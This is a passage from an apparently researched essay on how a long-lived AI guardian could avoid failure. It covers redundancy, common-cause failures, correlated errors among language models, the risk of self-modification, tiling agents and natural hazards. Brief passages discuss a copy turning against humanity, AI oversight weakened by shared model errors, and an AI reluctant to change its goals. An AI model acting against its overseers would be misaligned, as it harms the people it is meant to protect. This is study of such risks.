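A fixed number of copies can give the guardian a chance of lasting for ever if each copy becomes safer over time. Suppose the risk to each copy in century t is k/tᵃ, where k is the risk in the first century, and the guardian replaces lost copies every century. The chance of losing all N copies in century t is then kᴺ/t^(aN), and the sum of these chances over all centuries is finite whenever N is greater than 1/a. With k = 10% and a = 0.5, two copies are not quite enough, because the chance of losing both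 falls only as 1/t. For three copies the sum is about 0.26%, which gives a 99.7% chance of lasting for ever.

Sandberg and Armstrong conclude instead that, for a below 1, the number of copies must still grow logarithmically. They rescale time so that each copy faces a constant risk per unit of the new time, then apply their theorem. But as the risk falls, each new unit covers more ordinary time. The theorem assumes one round of repairs per unit, so the rescaling implicitly makes repairs rarer as the copies become safer. A guardian that kept repairing every century would not need the extra copies. For a = 1, they say a single extra copy is enough, which agrees with the calculation for a fixed repair interval but not with their rescaling.

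The required improvement can be very slow if there are many copies. With 1,000 independent copies, the total hazard stays finite for any a above 0.001. At a = 0.001, the risk to each copy halves only when the guardian's age grows by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, and the improvement needs to be only slightly faster than this.

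## Failures that strike every copy at once

Multiplying the copies' failure probabilities gives the probability that they all fail only if they fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that disables every copy together. One flood can disable two data centres in the same valley, and the same input can crash two computers running the same program. If the chance of such a failure never falls towards zero, it sets a hazard floor that adding copies cannot lower.

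### The beta-factor model

Let c be the probability that a shared cause destroys all N copies in a given year, and let q be the probability that any one copy fails that year for reasons of its own. If the guardian replaces failed copies at the end of each year, its chance of losing everything in a year is

c + (1 − c) × qᴺ ≈ c + qᴺ

Adding copies shrinks qᴺ but does nothing to c.

Engineers often estimate c with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed for nuclear reactors in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975). The model assumes that a fixed fraction β of each copy's failures come from causes that disable every copy. If each copy fails with total probability Q per year, then c = βQ and q = (1 − β)Q.

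Suppose a guardian has five copies, each copy fails with probability 10⁻³ a year, and 1% of failures hit all five at once. Independent causes destroy all five in the same year with probability (0.99 × 10⁻³)⁵, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Shared causes do so with probability 10⁻⁵, which is about ten billion times higher. Over a million years, the shared causes add up to a total hazard of 10, so the survival probability is e⁻¹⁰.

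| Copies | Yearly risk from independent causes | Yearly risk from shared causes | Survival over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | practically zero |
| 2 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 59,000 |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 5 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 22,000 |

The second copy makes total loss about 90 times rarer. All later copies together remove less than a tenth of the risk that remains.

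Engineers who follow the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 arrive at shared fractions between roughly 0.5% and 10%, so 1% is not especially pessimistic. To keep its chance of failure to 10% over a million years, the guardian in this example would need a shared fraction of about one in 10,000. Over a billion years, it would need about one in 10 million.

Correlated failures put a floor under the risk of losing every copy only when they come from causes that can affect every copy. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fraction r of the copies always survive or fail together and the rest are independent. The linked copies then count as one, so the chance of losing all M copies is μ^(1 + (1−r)M), where μ is the risk to a single copy. If 90% of the copies are linked, a guardian needs about 120 copies to be as safe as it would be with 13 independent ones, but adding more copies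 can still bring the risk as close to zero as desired.

### What the copies can share

The most obvious thing copies can share is a location. Sandberg and Armstrong give the example of copies that are all near one unstable star. Moving them apart helps against any disaster of limited reach, but not against one that destroys everything at once.

Copies that are far apart can still fail together if they share a design. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance unit and its backup ran the same software, and the same numerical overflow shut down both within a fraction of a second. A hundred identical backups would presumably have shut down too. Eubanks shows the value of variety with a game in which acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn until turn 999, when it is fatal. Players who act on every odd turn all die on that turn, but a varied population survives because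 some of its members did not act.

Different designs can also fail together if they depend on the same information. If all of a guardian's copies take asteroid orbits from one catalogue, an error in the catalogue misleads them all, and a vote among them would not reveal it.

A mistaken goal is the extreme case, because every copy has it from the start and error correction preserves it. Formation Research, an organisation that studies how bad arrangements could become permanent, argues that digital systems would be more stable in this respect than any human regime. Each change of leader in North Korea brought some variation in personality and competence, whereas a digital ruler need not vary at all. The organisation suggests introducing errors into such a system, restarting it regularly, or keeping it open to correction.

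For a guardian, the first two suggestions have serious drawbacks. Random errors would damage good goals as readily as bad ones, and Formation Research accepts that they would probably make a system generally less capable. Restarting the guardian from a stored copy would restore any mistaken goal the copy contains. The proposals are also meant for systems of roughly human ability, not for a superintelligence.

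### When the repair system fails

Copies also depend on whatever repairs them. If the repair system silently stopped working, the guardian would lose its copies one by one, even though no copy had become less reliable.

David Rosenthal's article *Keeping Bits Safe* describes how often this happens in ordinary data storage. One study followed more than 1.5 million disk drives for 41 months and found over 400,000 cases in which data had changed without any recorded error. More than 30,000 of these were discovered only when the storage system was rebuilding lost data and needed the remaining data to be sound. Another study examined the full range of methods for such rebuilding and found that all of them had flaws that could lose data.

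Rosenthal estimates from measurements at the physics laboratory CERN that storage systems of the time would have had to become at least a billion times more reliable to have a 50% chance of keeping every bit of a petabyte intact for a century. This is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate for a petabyte kept in five copies, because CERN measured individual storage systems rather than several that check each other. But Rosenthal doubts that such checking could close the gap at an affordable price, because the checking software has its own bugs and real failures are correlated.

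Sandberg and Armstrong propose a hierarchy of repair systems to deal with this. Several independent managers each look for destroyed copies and replace them. Since managers can also break, they count as copies too, and by the logarithmic growth theorem their number should increase with the logarithm of time. A higher-level system replaces faulty managers and the copies they manage. Further levels work the same way, so the structure resembles a tree that very slowly grows taller and occasionally replaces a broken leaf or branch.

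The tree helps if managers fail independently. If they all run the same software, one bug can disable every branch, and extra levels add more software that could contain one. Sandberg and Armstrong concede that flaws in the architecture could limit the scheme, and that external common causes always will. Beyond a certain point, these risks dominate the chance that all copies fail by coincidence, and expanding the tree no longer helps. They think common causes are likely to dominate in reality, so their theorem mainly describes what a guardian could achieve if it had already dealt with common causes.

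### Programs written separately

Having separate teams write different programs for the same job seems like a remedy for shared design flaws. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

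The programs were individually reliable, failing on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

In the published counts, two programs chosen at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million, three all failed on about 1.1, and four on about 0.09. Each program added after the second made joint failure about 12 times rarer, while an independent program of average quality would have made it about 1,400 times rarer. Even so, a majority vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single average program.

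*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985), explains why programs written by separate teams may still tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Even if the teams never communicate, the chance that N programs all fail is the average of θ(x)ᴺ over the inputs. This is at least as large as the Nth power of the average of θ(x), which is what the chance would be if the failures were independent.

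Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the rest. A single program fails 0.1% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they do so once in 10,000. Each additional program reduces joint failures tenfold instead of a thousandfold.

This example still has no floor, because every hard input has some chance of being handled correctly. A floor appears if there are inputs on which every program anyone would write fails. Knight and Leveson found no input on which all 27 programs failed, so their experiment refutes independence but does not demonstrate a floor. It could not have detected every floor, because an error in the specification would have made the reference program wrong too, and a million random inputs may not include the rare one that an attacker looking for shared flaws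 would choose.

### The error floor in quantum memory

Floors are easier to observe in quantum computers because qubits, their basic units of memory, make errors far more often than ordinary memory does. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) stored a bit in a repetition code, which spreads the bit along a row of qubits and repeatedly compares neighbours. The code's distance is the number of qubits that hold the data. A code of distance 29 can correct up to 14 simultaneous errors of the type it guards against.

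Between distances 5 and 11, the code behaved as the theory of independent errors predicts, and adding two qubits to the row made errors about 8.4 times rarer. Above distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at around 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle of error correction. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate at distance 29 would have been about 3 million times lower than at distance 15.

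The experiment ran for 20 billion cycles, or 5.5 hours, and six large bursts of errors hit the processor in that time. Each burst affected roughly 30 neighbouring qubits and faded within about a millisecond. These bursts caused the failures at the highest code distances. The processor completes about 3 billion cycles an hour, so even an error rate of one failure per 3 billion cycles means roughly one failure an hour.

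*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported an earlier error floor near 10⁻⁶, caused by a high-energy event. Google then changed the superconducting layers around each qubit so that the disturbances radiation leaves in the metal could not easily cause errors, a technique known as gap engineering. This lowered the floor about ten-thousandfold, to the level set by the hourly bursts, whose cause was then unknown.

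Later work has largely identified the cause. Kurilovich and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, found that radiation still shifts the frequencies of many qubits at once in the improved chips. *Correlated Error Bursts and QEC* (2026), a set of slides on the same work, reports that changing the sequence of control pulses shortens the bursts from about 1 millisecond to about 50 microseconds, though it doesn't stop the radiation.

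In *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies* (2026), Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues tested whether protons and neutrons from cosmic rays could be responsible for the 10⁻¹⁰ floor. These particles deposit about ten times as much energy in a chip as more common radiation. The researchers exposed gap-engineered chips to alpha particles, which can deposit similar amounts. Gap engineering made the resulting bursts of correlated errors milder and shorter but did not eliminate them, which supports cosmic rays as a major source of the floor.

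Distance alone may not make qubits independent either. *Characterizing Quantum Error Correction Performance of Radiation-induced Errors* (Baity, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cosmic-ray particle striking a 17-qubit chip. The stored bit almost immediately became no more reliable than a coin toss, because vibrations carried the damage across the chip. Placing the qubits two or four times as far apart made little difference on its own. A copper layer on the back of the chip, which weakens the vibrations, helped considerably, and adding wider spacing restored normal performance.

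*Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes another Google experiment, which protected against errors by repeating the same measurement over more cycles instead of adding qubits. The benefit of further repetition dropped sharply after about 10 cycles, because qubits occasionally heated up into a high-energy state and corrupted neighbouring measurements for 10 to 15 cycles. A new circuit that regularly resets every qubit removed this problem and lowered the error probability at 60 cycles about a hundredfold, to at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. A single burst from ionising radiation set the new limit. Google expects that continuing for more than about 1,000 cycles would outlast such bursts.

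These experiments are the best available evidence that engineers can lower a common-cause floor by several orders of magnitude. But the failures happened every few seconds or hours, so researchers could study them, change the design and check the result. Engineers protecting a guardian would have no such data on a common cause that strikes once in a million years before it destroyed the guardian.

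### Language models that make the same mistakes

A guardian's copies would have to exercise judgment as well as store data. Today's language models offer some evidence on whether different AI systems make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

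Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for how often accurate models agree because both are right.

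Neither result gives a value for β. The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model is wrong when the other is. Mistakes in the official answers may also account for some of the agreement, since two models that both answer a mislabelled question correctly appear to share an error. This could affect the best models most, because they make fewer real mistakes.

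Even so, the trend is a bad sign for a guardian that relies on votes among different AI systems. Suppose each of five systems misjudges 10% of threats. If their errors were independent, all five would misjudge only one threat in 100,000. But if 2% of threats fool every system, all five will misjudge at least one in 50, and adding a sixth system would not lower that minimum.

### Can diversity remove the floor?

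A guardian could reduce shared failures by making its copies as different as possible. In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) showed theoretically that programs built by two different methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided that inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. But the probability of joint failure can't fall below the probability of an event that is certain to defeat both.

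In the example with five copies, the shared hazard was 10⁻⁵ a year. If the guardian adds a completely different design, and only 1% of the causes that disable one design also disable the other, the shared hazard falls to about 10⁻⁷ a year. Another kind of separation, such as independent sources of information, might reduce it by another factor of 100.

Over an endless future, the total shared hazard has to be finite. If each copy's failure rate stays constant, this requires the shared fraction β to keep falling. The shared hazard here starts at 0.1% per century, so by the earlier calculation, halving β about every 7,000 years would keep the guardian within a 10% risk budget.

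The guardian could also add new kinds of separation at growing intervals. If each one reduces the shared hazard a hundredfold, the guardian has to add the next before its age grows another hundredfold, by the same arithmetic as for logarithmic growth in copies. From the same starting hazard, adding one each time its age grows fiftyfold would keep the total hazard just under 0.1 and require only seven additions before the last stars go cold.

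Seven additions are enough only if each is as effective as the one before. Knight and Leveson's programs were far from independent even though the students worked separately. The shared causes of failure that are easiest to eliminate are also likely to be eliminated first. Once the copies have different locations, designs and sources of information, the remaining shared causes are things that all copies must have in common, including the laws of physics and the people they protect.

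The goal is the hardest of these to diversify. Copies with the same goal share any mistake in it, but giving them different goals may lead them to work against one another. Separate teams could each specify what protecting humanity means, but they would probably find the same parts of the question difficult.

Diversity also adds a risk. Redundancy protects against copies that stop working, but one copy that turns against humanity may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and each new design is another chance for that to happen. Suppose each design has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe that the others cannot stop. Suppose also that the shared hazard is 10⁻⁵ a year with one design and falls a hundredfold with each design added. With three designs, the two risks total about 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year, and adding a fourth doesn't reduce the total. At that rate, the guardian would have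 only about a 2% chance of lasting a billion years.

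## Risk that comes with each change rather than each century

A new design can protect the guardian from flaws in its old ones, but adopting it is risky. Every upgrade, every rewrite of the guardian's own code and every new technology it lets people use also carries a risk. The total of these transition risks depends on the number of changes and how dangerous each one is, regardless of how many centuries they take.

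### A risk budget for changes

If each of k changes has the same small probability p of causing a guardian failure, the total hazard from changes is about kp. A budget of 1% over a million changes therefore allows

p ≤ 0.01/1,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

per change. A guardian that upgraded itself once a year would make its million changes in a million years. To continue at that pace for a billion years on the same budget, it would need a risk of 10⁻¹¹ per upgrade.

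If the number of risky changes is finite, their total hazard is finite too, even if later changes are no safer than earlier ones. If changes go on for ever, the condition for lasting for ever is the same as before, with changes in place of centuries. A constant risk per change makes failure certain, and so does a risk of c/n for the n-th change, but c/n² leaves some chance of never failing. One way to keep the total risk within 1% is to allow the n-th change a risk of 1%/(n(n + 1)). This allows 0.5% for the first change, 0.17% for the second and 0.08% for the third, and the infinite series adds up to exactly 1%. The millionth change is allowed only about 10⁻¹⁴, a millionth of its share if the 1% were split equally among a million changes.

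Waiting longer between changes also limits the total risk. A guardian that upgrades itself only when its age doubles makes about 40 upgrades in a trillion centuries. If each upgrade carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the total risk is about 0.4%. This guardian would still fail eventually in an endless future, but its total hazard would not reach 1 until it was about 10³⁰¹⁰ centuries old.

### When an upgrade is worth its risk

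A guardian could avoid transition risk by never changing, but it would then keep whatever state risk it already had. An upgrade is worth making if the risk of making it is smaller than the state risk it removes over all future centuries.

In an invented example, a guardian starts with a hazard rate of one in a million per century. Each upgrade halves that rate but has a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster, and the guardian makes all its upgrades early. Over a billion years, a guardian that never upgrades has a total hazard of 10 and almost certainly fails. The best number of upgrades is 13. Together they add a hazard of 0.013 and reduce the hazard over the remaining centuries to 0.0012, so the chance of survival is 98.6%. A fourteenth upgrade would add 0.001 and remove only 0.0006. For a future of a hundred trillion years, the best number is 29, and the chance of survival is still 97%.

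No number of upgrades at this fixed risk would let the guardian survive an endless future. If it stops upgrading, a constant hazard remains, and if it never stops, the 0.1% risk from each upgrade accumulates without limit. It can last for ever only if the upgrades themselves become less risky while continuing to reduce the hazard.

An AI might also make few changes by choice. The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. One reason is that an AI may be unsure whether a more capable version would share its goals, which is much the same problem faced by the humans who built it. But reluctance to change keeps the total hazard low only if the guardian is already safe enough.

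### Could dangerous inventions run out?

People may keep inventing things that could destroy them, which adds to the risk from the guardian's own upgrades. The argument from technological maturity is that this danger must end, but it depends on several premises, none of which is secure. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy the civilisation that draws them. If the urn holds a limited number of balls, the risk from drawing them stops when it is empty. Ord similarly suggests in *The Precipice* that there may be a limited stock of new human-made risks and that humanity may reach a technological ceiling. The argument is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to become more careful.

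The first premise is that the stock of possible dangerous inventions is small enough, since a finite stock can still be enormous. There are about 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible genetic sequences of 10,000 letters, roughly the length of many viral genomes. Nobody could test them one by one, and even a minute risk from each would make disaster almost certain. The argument works better if dangerous inventions fall into a few families and one defence works against a whole family. Even then, the total risk must be small as well as finite. With a hundred dangerous inventions, the chance of surviving them all is 0.6% if each carries a 5% risk, but 99% if each carries a 0.01% risk.

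Another premise is that humanity makes each invention only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what would happen if a disaster returned the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through nuclear standoffs and the past century's other dangers again, and after enough repetitions a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable. To keep these risks from recurring, a guardian would have to prevent large recoverable disasters as well as final ones.

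The argument also assumes that an invention stops being dangerous once the world has survived its arrival. Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, because the risk of nuclear war continues for as long as the weapons exist. Running out of new inventions would end the transition risk, but this state risk would remain. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, a technological ceiling would be as fatal in the long run as a deliberate halt. Technological maturity helps only if it brings defences that keep lowering the remaining hazard, or that lower it enough to make survival likely over a finite future.

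### Transition risk in an economic model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also build a model in which the act of developing technology is dangerous. With safety policy held fixed, the hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × Ȧ^ζ

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the speed at which it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent α determines whether advanced technologies are riskier to develop than simple ones at a given speed. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much riskier it is to develop technologies quickly.

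Developing technology twice as fast multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent on the same set of inventions, so their total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The total doubles if ζ is 2 and falls by about 30% if ζ is one half. If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference and slowing down would only postpone the danger. This is the case in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, where each experiment carries its own risk regardless of when it happens. Safety policy can widen the range of conditions in which faster progress lowers the total, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

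In the Russian roulette case, α is −1 and ζ is 1, and every doubling of technology adds the same hazard, about 0.69c. With c = 1%, ten doublings add 6.9%, and endless doublings make catastrophe certain. If ζ stays at 1, endless progress is survivable only if α is below −1, so that each doubling is less dangerous than the one before. At α = −1.5, each doubling adds about 71% as much hazard as the previous one, and the total is finite. We have little historical reason to expect doublings to become less dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant rate, anyone who thinks the hazard rate has risen must conclude that it rose because each proportional step became more dangerous.

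Complete stagnation is the safest path in this model whenever ζ is above zero, because the hazard rate is zero when no new technology appears. The first model implies the opposite because all its risk comes from existing technologies rather than from the development of new ones. A guardian would face both kinds of risk, so it should not stop developing technology until the state risk is low enough for the time remaining. By this reasoning, Tegmark's Gatekeeper would be safe only if it froze technology at a level with almost no state risk.

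### A single system that must keep learning

Even in a technologically mature world, the guardian might have to keep changing itself. Eubanks contrasts a single intelligent system with a population of many independent copies, which can learn by trial and error, as species do, because the population survives when some of its members die. A single system cannot learn from a fatal mistake, so it has to predict every danger correctly the first time.

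In Eubanks's game of safe and fatal turns, acting on a safe turn extends the player's life and passing is always harmless, so a single player doesn't have to understand its whole environment. If acting is safe on every even-numbered turn and every prime-numbered one, a player that acts only on even turns survives forever without knowing anything about primes. But it can't be sure that even turns will stay safe, just as a rule that day and night alternate every several hours works only until a solar eclipse. Eubanks concludes that a single system must keep looking for broader rules and so keep growing more complex.

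The game is too generous to a guardian because passing does not protect humanity from threats such as a plague, which arrive whether or not the guardian acts. But it is also too harsh, because a guardian with many copies could try each upgrade on one copy before giving it to the rest. If one upgrade in 1,000 is disastrous and the trial misses one disastrous upgrade in 1,000, the risk falls to one in a million per upgrade. That is still a hundred times too high to keep the total risk from a million upgrades to 1%, and it assumes that the other copies can contain the one that went wrong. If every copy receives an upgrade at once, the guardian has no such protection and is effectively a single system for that change.

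### What the halting problem rules out

Eubanks also argues that a self-modifying system cannot be sure what it will become. Humans have strong survival instincts and still fall asleep while driving. A machine that can rewrite itself could fix that kind of fault, but it could also permanently switch off its sense of pain or hunger. Even if its most basic rule were never to destroy itself, to be sure of keeping that rule it would have to foresee every situation that might lead it to change its rules, then every further change its altered self might make, and so on.

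He connects this to Turing's halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this for all programs. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to check whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite, making the answer wrong. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. Eubanks infers that no general method can determine whether self-modifying robots will eventually destroy themselves.

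That is true of robots in general, but a guardian's builders need to know about only one robot. They can restrict themselves to programs simple enough to prove things about. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten and then exits will stop. The guardian can likewise reject any upgrade that comes without a proof. Eubanks partly concedes this, quoting Byron Cook, who led a project on automatic termination proofs and hoped for tools that would work on 99.9% of human-written programs. If such a tool gives no answer for the remaining 0.1%, the guardian can reject those programs, missing some useful upgrades but taking no extra risk.

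Eubanks then multiplies the survival chance of any single system by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number for the probability that a program will eventually stop if coin tosses determine each of its bits. No algorithm can compute Ω in full, and Eubanks treats it as an unknown reduction in the chance of survival. But a guardian would not be a random program, so Ω is not its failure rate. Ω also depends on the programming language used to define it, and a suitable choice of language can bring it arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, but a guardian's chance of survival can't depend on that choice.

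A harder problem remains, because a guardian that lasts a billion years will have successors that nobody has designed yet, and its builders can't prove anything about those successors' code in advance. The builders would need some assurance that each version will approve only safe successors.

### Why testing each change may not be enough

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this kind of chain. In the paper, an agent is "tiling" if it approves successors that closely resemble it, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The paper's announcement says that no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe should arise independently at each self-modification.

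Statistical testing doesn't meet this requirement for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how an AI represents its goals. A test measures a modified system's average performance on a set of problems, and some chance of an undetected flaw remains after each test. By the 3/T bound, showing with 95% confidence that a single change has a risk below 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million independent trials without a failure, and the guardian would have to repeat this for each of its million changes.

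Proofs are different because, if their axioms are true, the conclusion of every correct proof is true, whether it is the first or the millionth. A million changes that each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. If the only risk is a 0.1% chance that the shared axioms are false, the chance of any failure across all million changes is at most 0.1%. Correlation between changes is helpful because a single bad change can be enough to cause failure, whereas correlation between copies is dangerous because the guardian fails only if all of them fail.

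Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider proof suitable only for certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages, and mainly inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. The kind of logic they use is a poor fit for most of the outside world.

A commenter on the announcement doubted that such work would ever be relevant, because so many other models of a self-improving AI were possible. He thought the paper's model no more likely to be useful than one based on the Chinese economy. The reply was that a simple formal model at least lets researchers say exactly what is still missing. That defends the research but gives no reason to think that a real guardian would resemble the model.

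### The Löbian obstacle and later work

In the simplest version of such a chain, each agent acts only on proofs and tries to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. This fails if the successor uses the same proof system. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this system proves the statement, the statement is true" can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement could prove everything, including falsehoods. An agent can safely trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation is weaker than the last, and the chain may eventually end.

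Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes their two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. The paper adds a third solution, which uses a non-standard notion of when a statement may be asserted. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended their work only very crudely to agents that reason with probabilities, and they left open how such agents should decide whether to modify themselves.

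Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the obstacle by changing how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and proposes two that stay consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers heuristic estimators, hypothetical procedures that revise an estimate in response to arguments that fall short of proof. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent such a procedure from trusting itself, but the paper says that nobody can properly investigate this without a clearer idea of how the procedure would work.

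Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes whatever action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. For every plan that involves rewriting itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

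The proof is short, but it assumes an agent that can work out every future decision in one huge calculation. A realistic agent has to think again when a new situation arises, and its earlier self can't predict what it will conclude. An agent that decides case by case can choose a worse option than the best one available. Suppose it would earn $10 for pressing a green button twice or $5 for pressing a red one twice, and it loses its memory in between. It may press red because it expects its other self to do so. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues first assume that the agent's separate decisions always fit together, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. They then try weaker assumptions, but say that such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

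A more basic limitation for a guardian's risk budget is that these results leave out p, the probability that an upgrade goes wrong by accident. They address whether an agent would want to change itself, and they assume that every self-modification works as intended.

Another approach is to prevent the system from modifying part of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* notes that restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite can turn the problem into an easier one. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about Demski's research, suggested that keeping an AI's upper level fixed might make it easier to argue that the AI will keep its desirable properties while its lower levels become very powerful.

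*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea to current AI. A language model stays frozen, and the agent may modify only a small add-on that steers the model and the software around it. Each modification must pass a statistical test, and all the tests draw on one fixed error budget. The guarantee is meant to hold however many times the agent tests itself. But the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model can already produce. A guardian built this way could not acquire an ability that its frozen model lacked, even if a new threat required it, and any flaw in that model would remain a state risk for as long as the guardian ran.

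## Natural hazards that may set a lower limit on risk

Some state risks, such as those from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, threatened humanity long before computers existed, and a better-designed guardian wouldn't make these events rarer. If the guardian can't reduce the danger from them towards zero, they set a hazard floor.

### What two million years of survival imply

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated all natural extinction risks together, including undiscovered ones, from how long humans have survived. Our genus, *Homo*, is about 2 million years old. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 per year, a genus would last that long only 10% of the time, and less often at higher risks, so the true risk is probably lower. This is the 3/T calculation with a threshold of 10% instead of 5%.

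A shorter record or a stricter threshold gives a weaker bound. Counting only the 200,000 years of anatomically modern humans gives a bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. Also lowering the threshold to one in a million gives 1 in 14,000, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are almost certain the risk is below that.

A constant risk of 1 in 870,000 per year gives a cumulative hazard of 1.15 over a million years, or a 32% chance of survival. Over a billion years, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁹⁹. This rate is an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower, but the bound alone doesn't show that humanity would last even a million years without protection.

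Survivorship bias could also make the record misleading. Only a species that has survived can study its past, so that past might look safe even if the risk had been high. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed that early humans had to pass some step, such as the origin of language, before they could study their past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bound, however low that rate is. When the extinction risk is high, the few lineages that survive to take the step mostly take it unusually early and so have short records, which means that a long record is still evidence of low risk.

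The bias is severe only if the step takes a nearly fixed time. If science could never arise in less than 200,000 years, every scientist would belong to a species that had survived at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed delay implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

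Extinct hominins provide a check that depends less on our own survival. The median hominin species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on the correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant risk, that corresponds to an extinction risk of between 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million per year, so the bound may be close to the actual risk for hominins without advanced technology. It doesn't cover risks that have grown since then, such as the risk that a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates.

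### Impacts and eruptions

An asteroid about 10 km across can cause extinctions worldwide. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) estimates that one hits Earth every few hundred million years. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) finds only 0.8 ± 0.3 such impacts per billion years, compared with about 7 in earlier studies. Those studies extrapolated from asteroids about 1 km across, but a large near-Earth asteroid is only about half as likely to hit Earth as a small one. The earlier studies also assumed there were five large ones, when there are only two or three.

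A typical near-Earth object lasts about 10 million years, but new ones keep replacing those that disappear, so the rate at which they hit Earth stays roughly constant. A guardian could lower that rate by cataloguing the objects and deflecting any on a collision course.

Long-period comets are harder to deal with than asteroids. According to *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets*, one with a radius of more than 1 km hits the Earth about every 150 million years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes that astronomers know less about these comets than about asteroids, and that the comets can arrive three times as fast. At that speed, a comet carries nine times as much energy per kilogram and leaves less time to deflect it.

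Estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt vary even more. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one study that estimates an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 1.1 million years, and a newer study that estimates one every 17,000 years. If the newer figure is right, the genus *Homo* has lived through almost 120 of them. The 3/T bound then puts the average chance that such an eruption kills everyone below about 2.5%.

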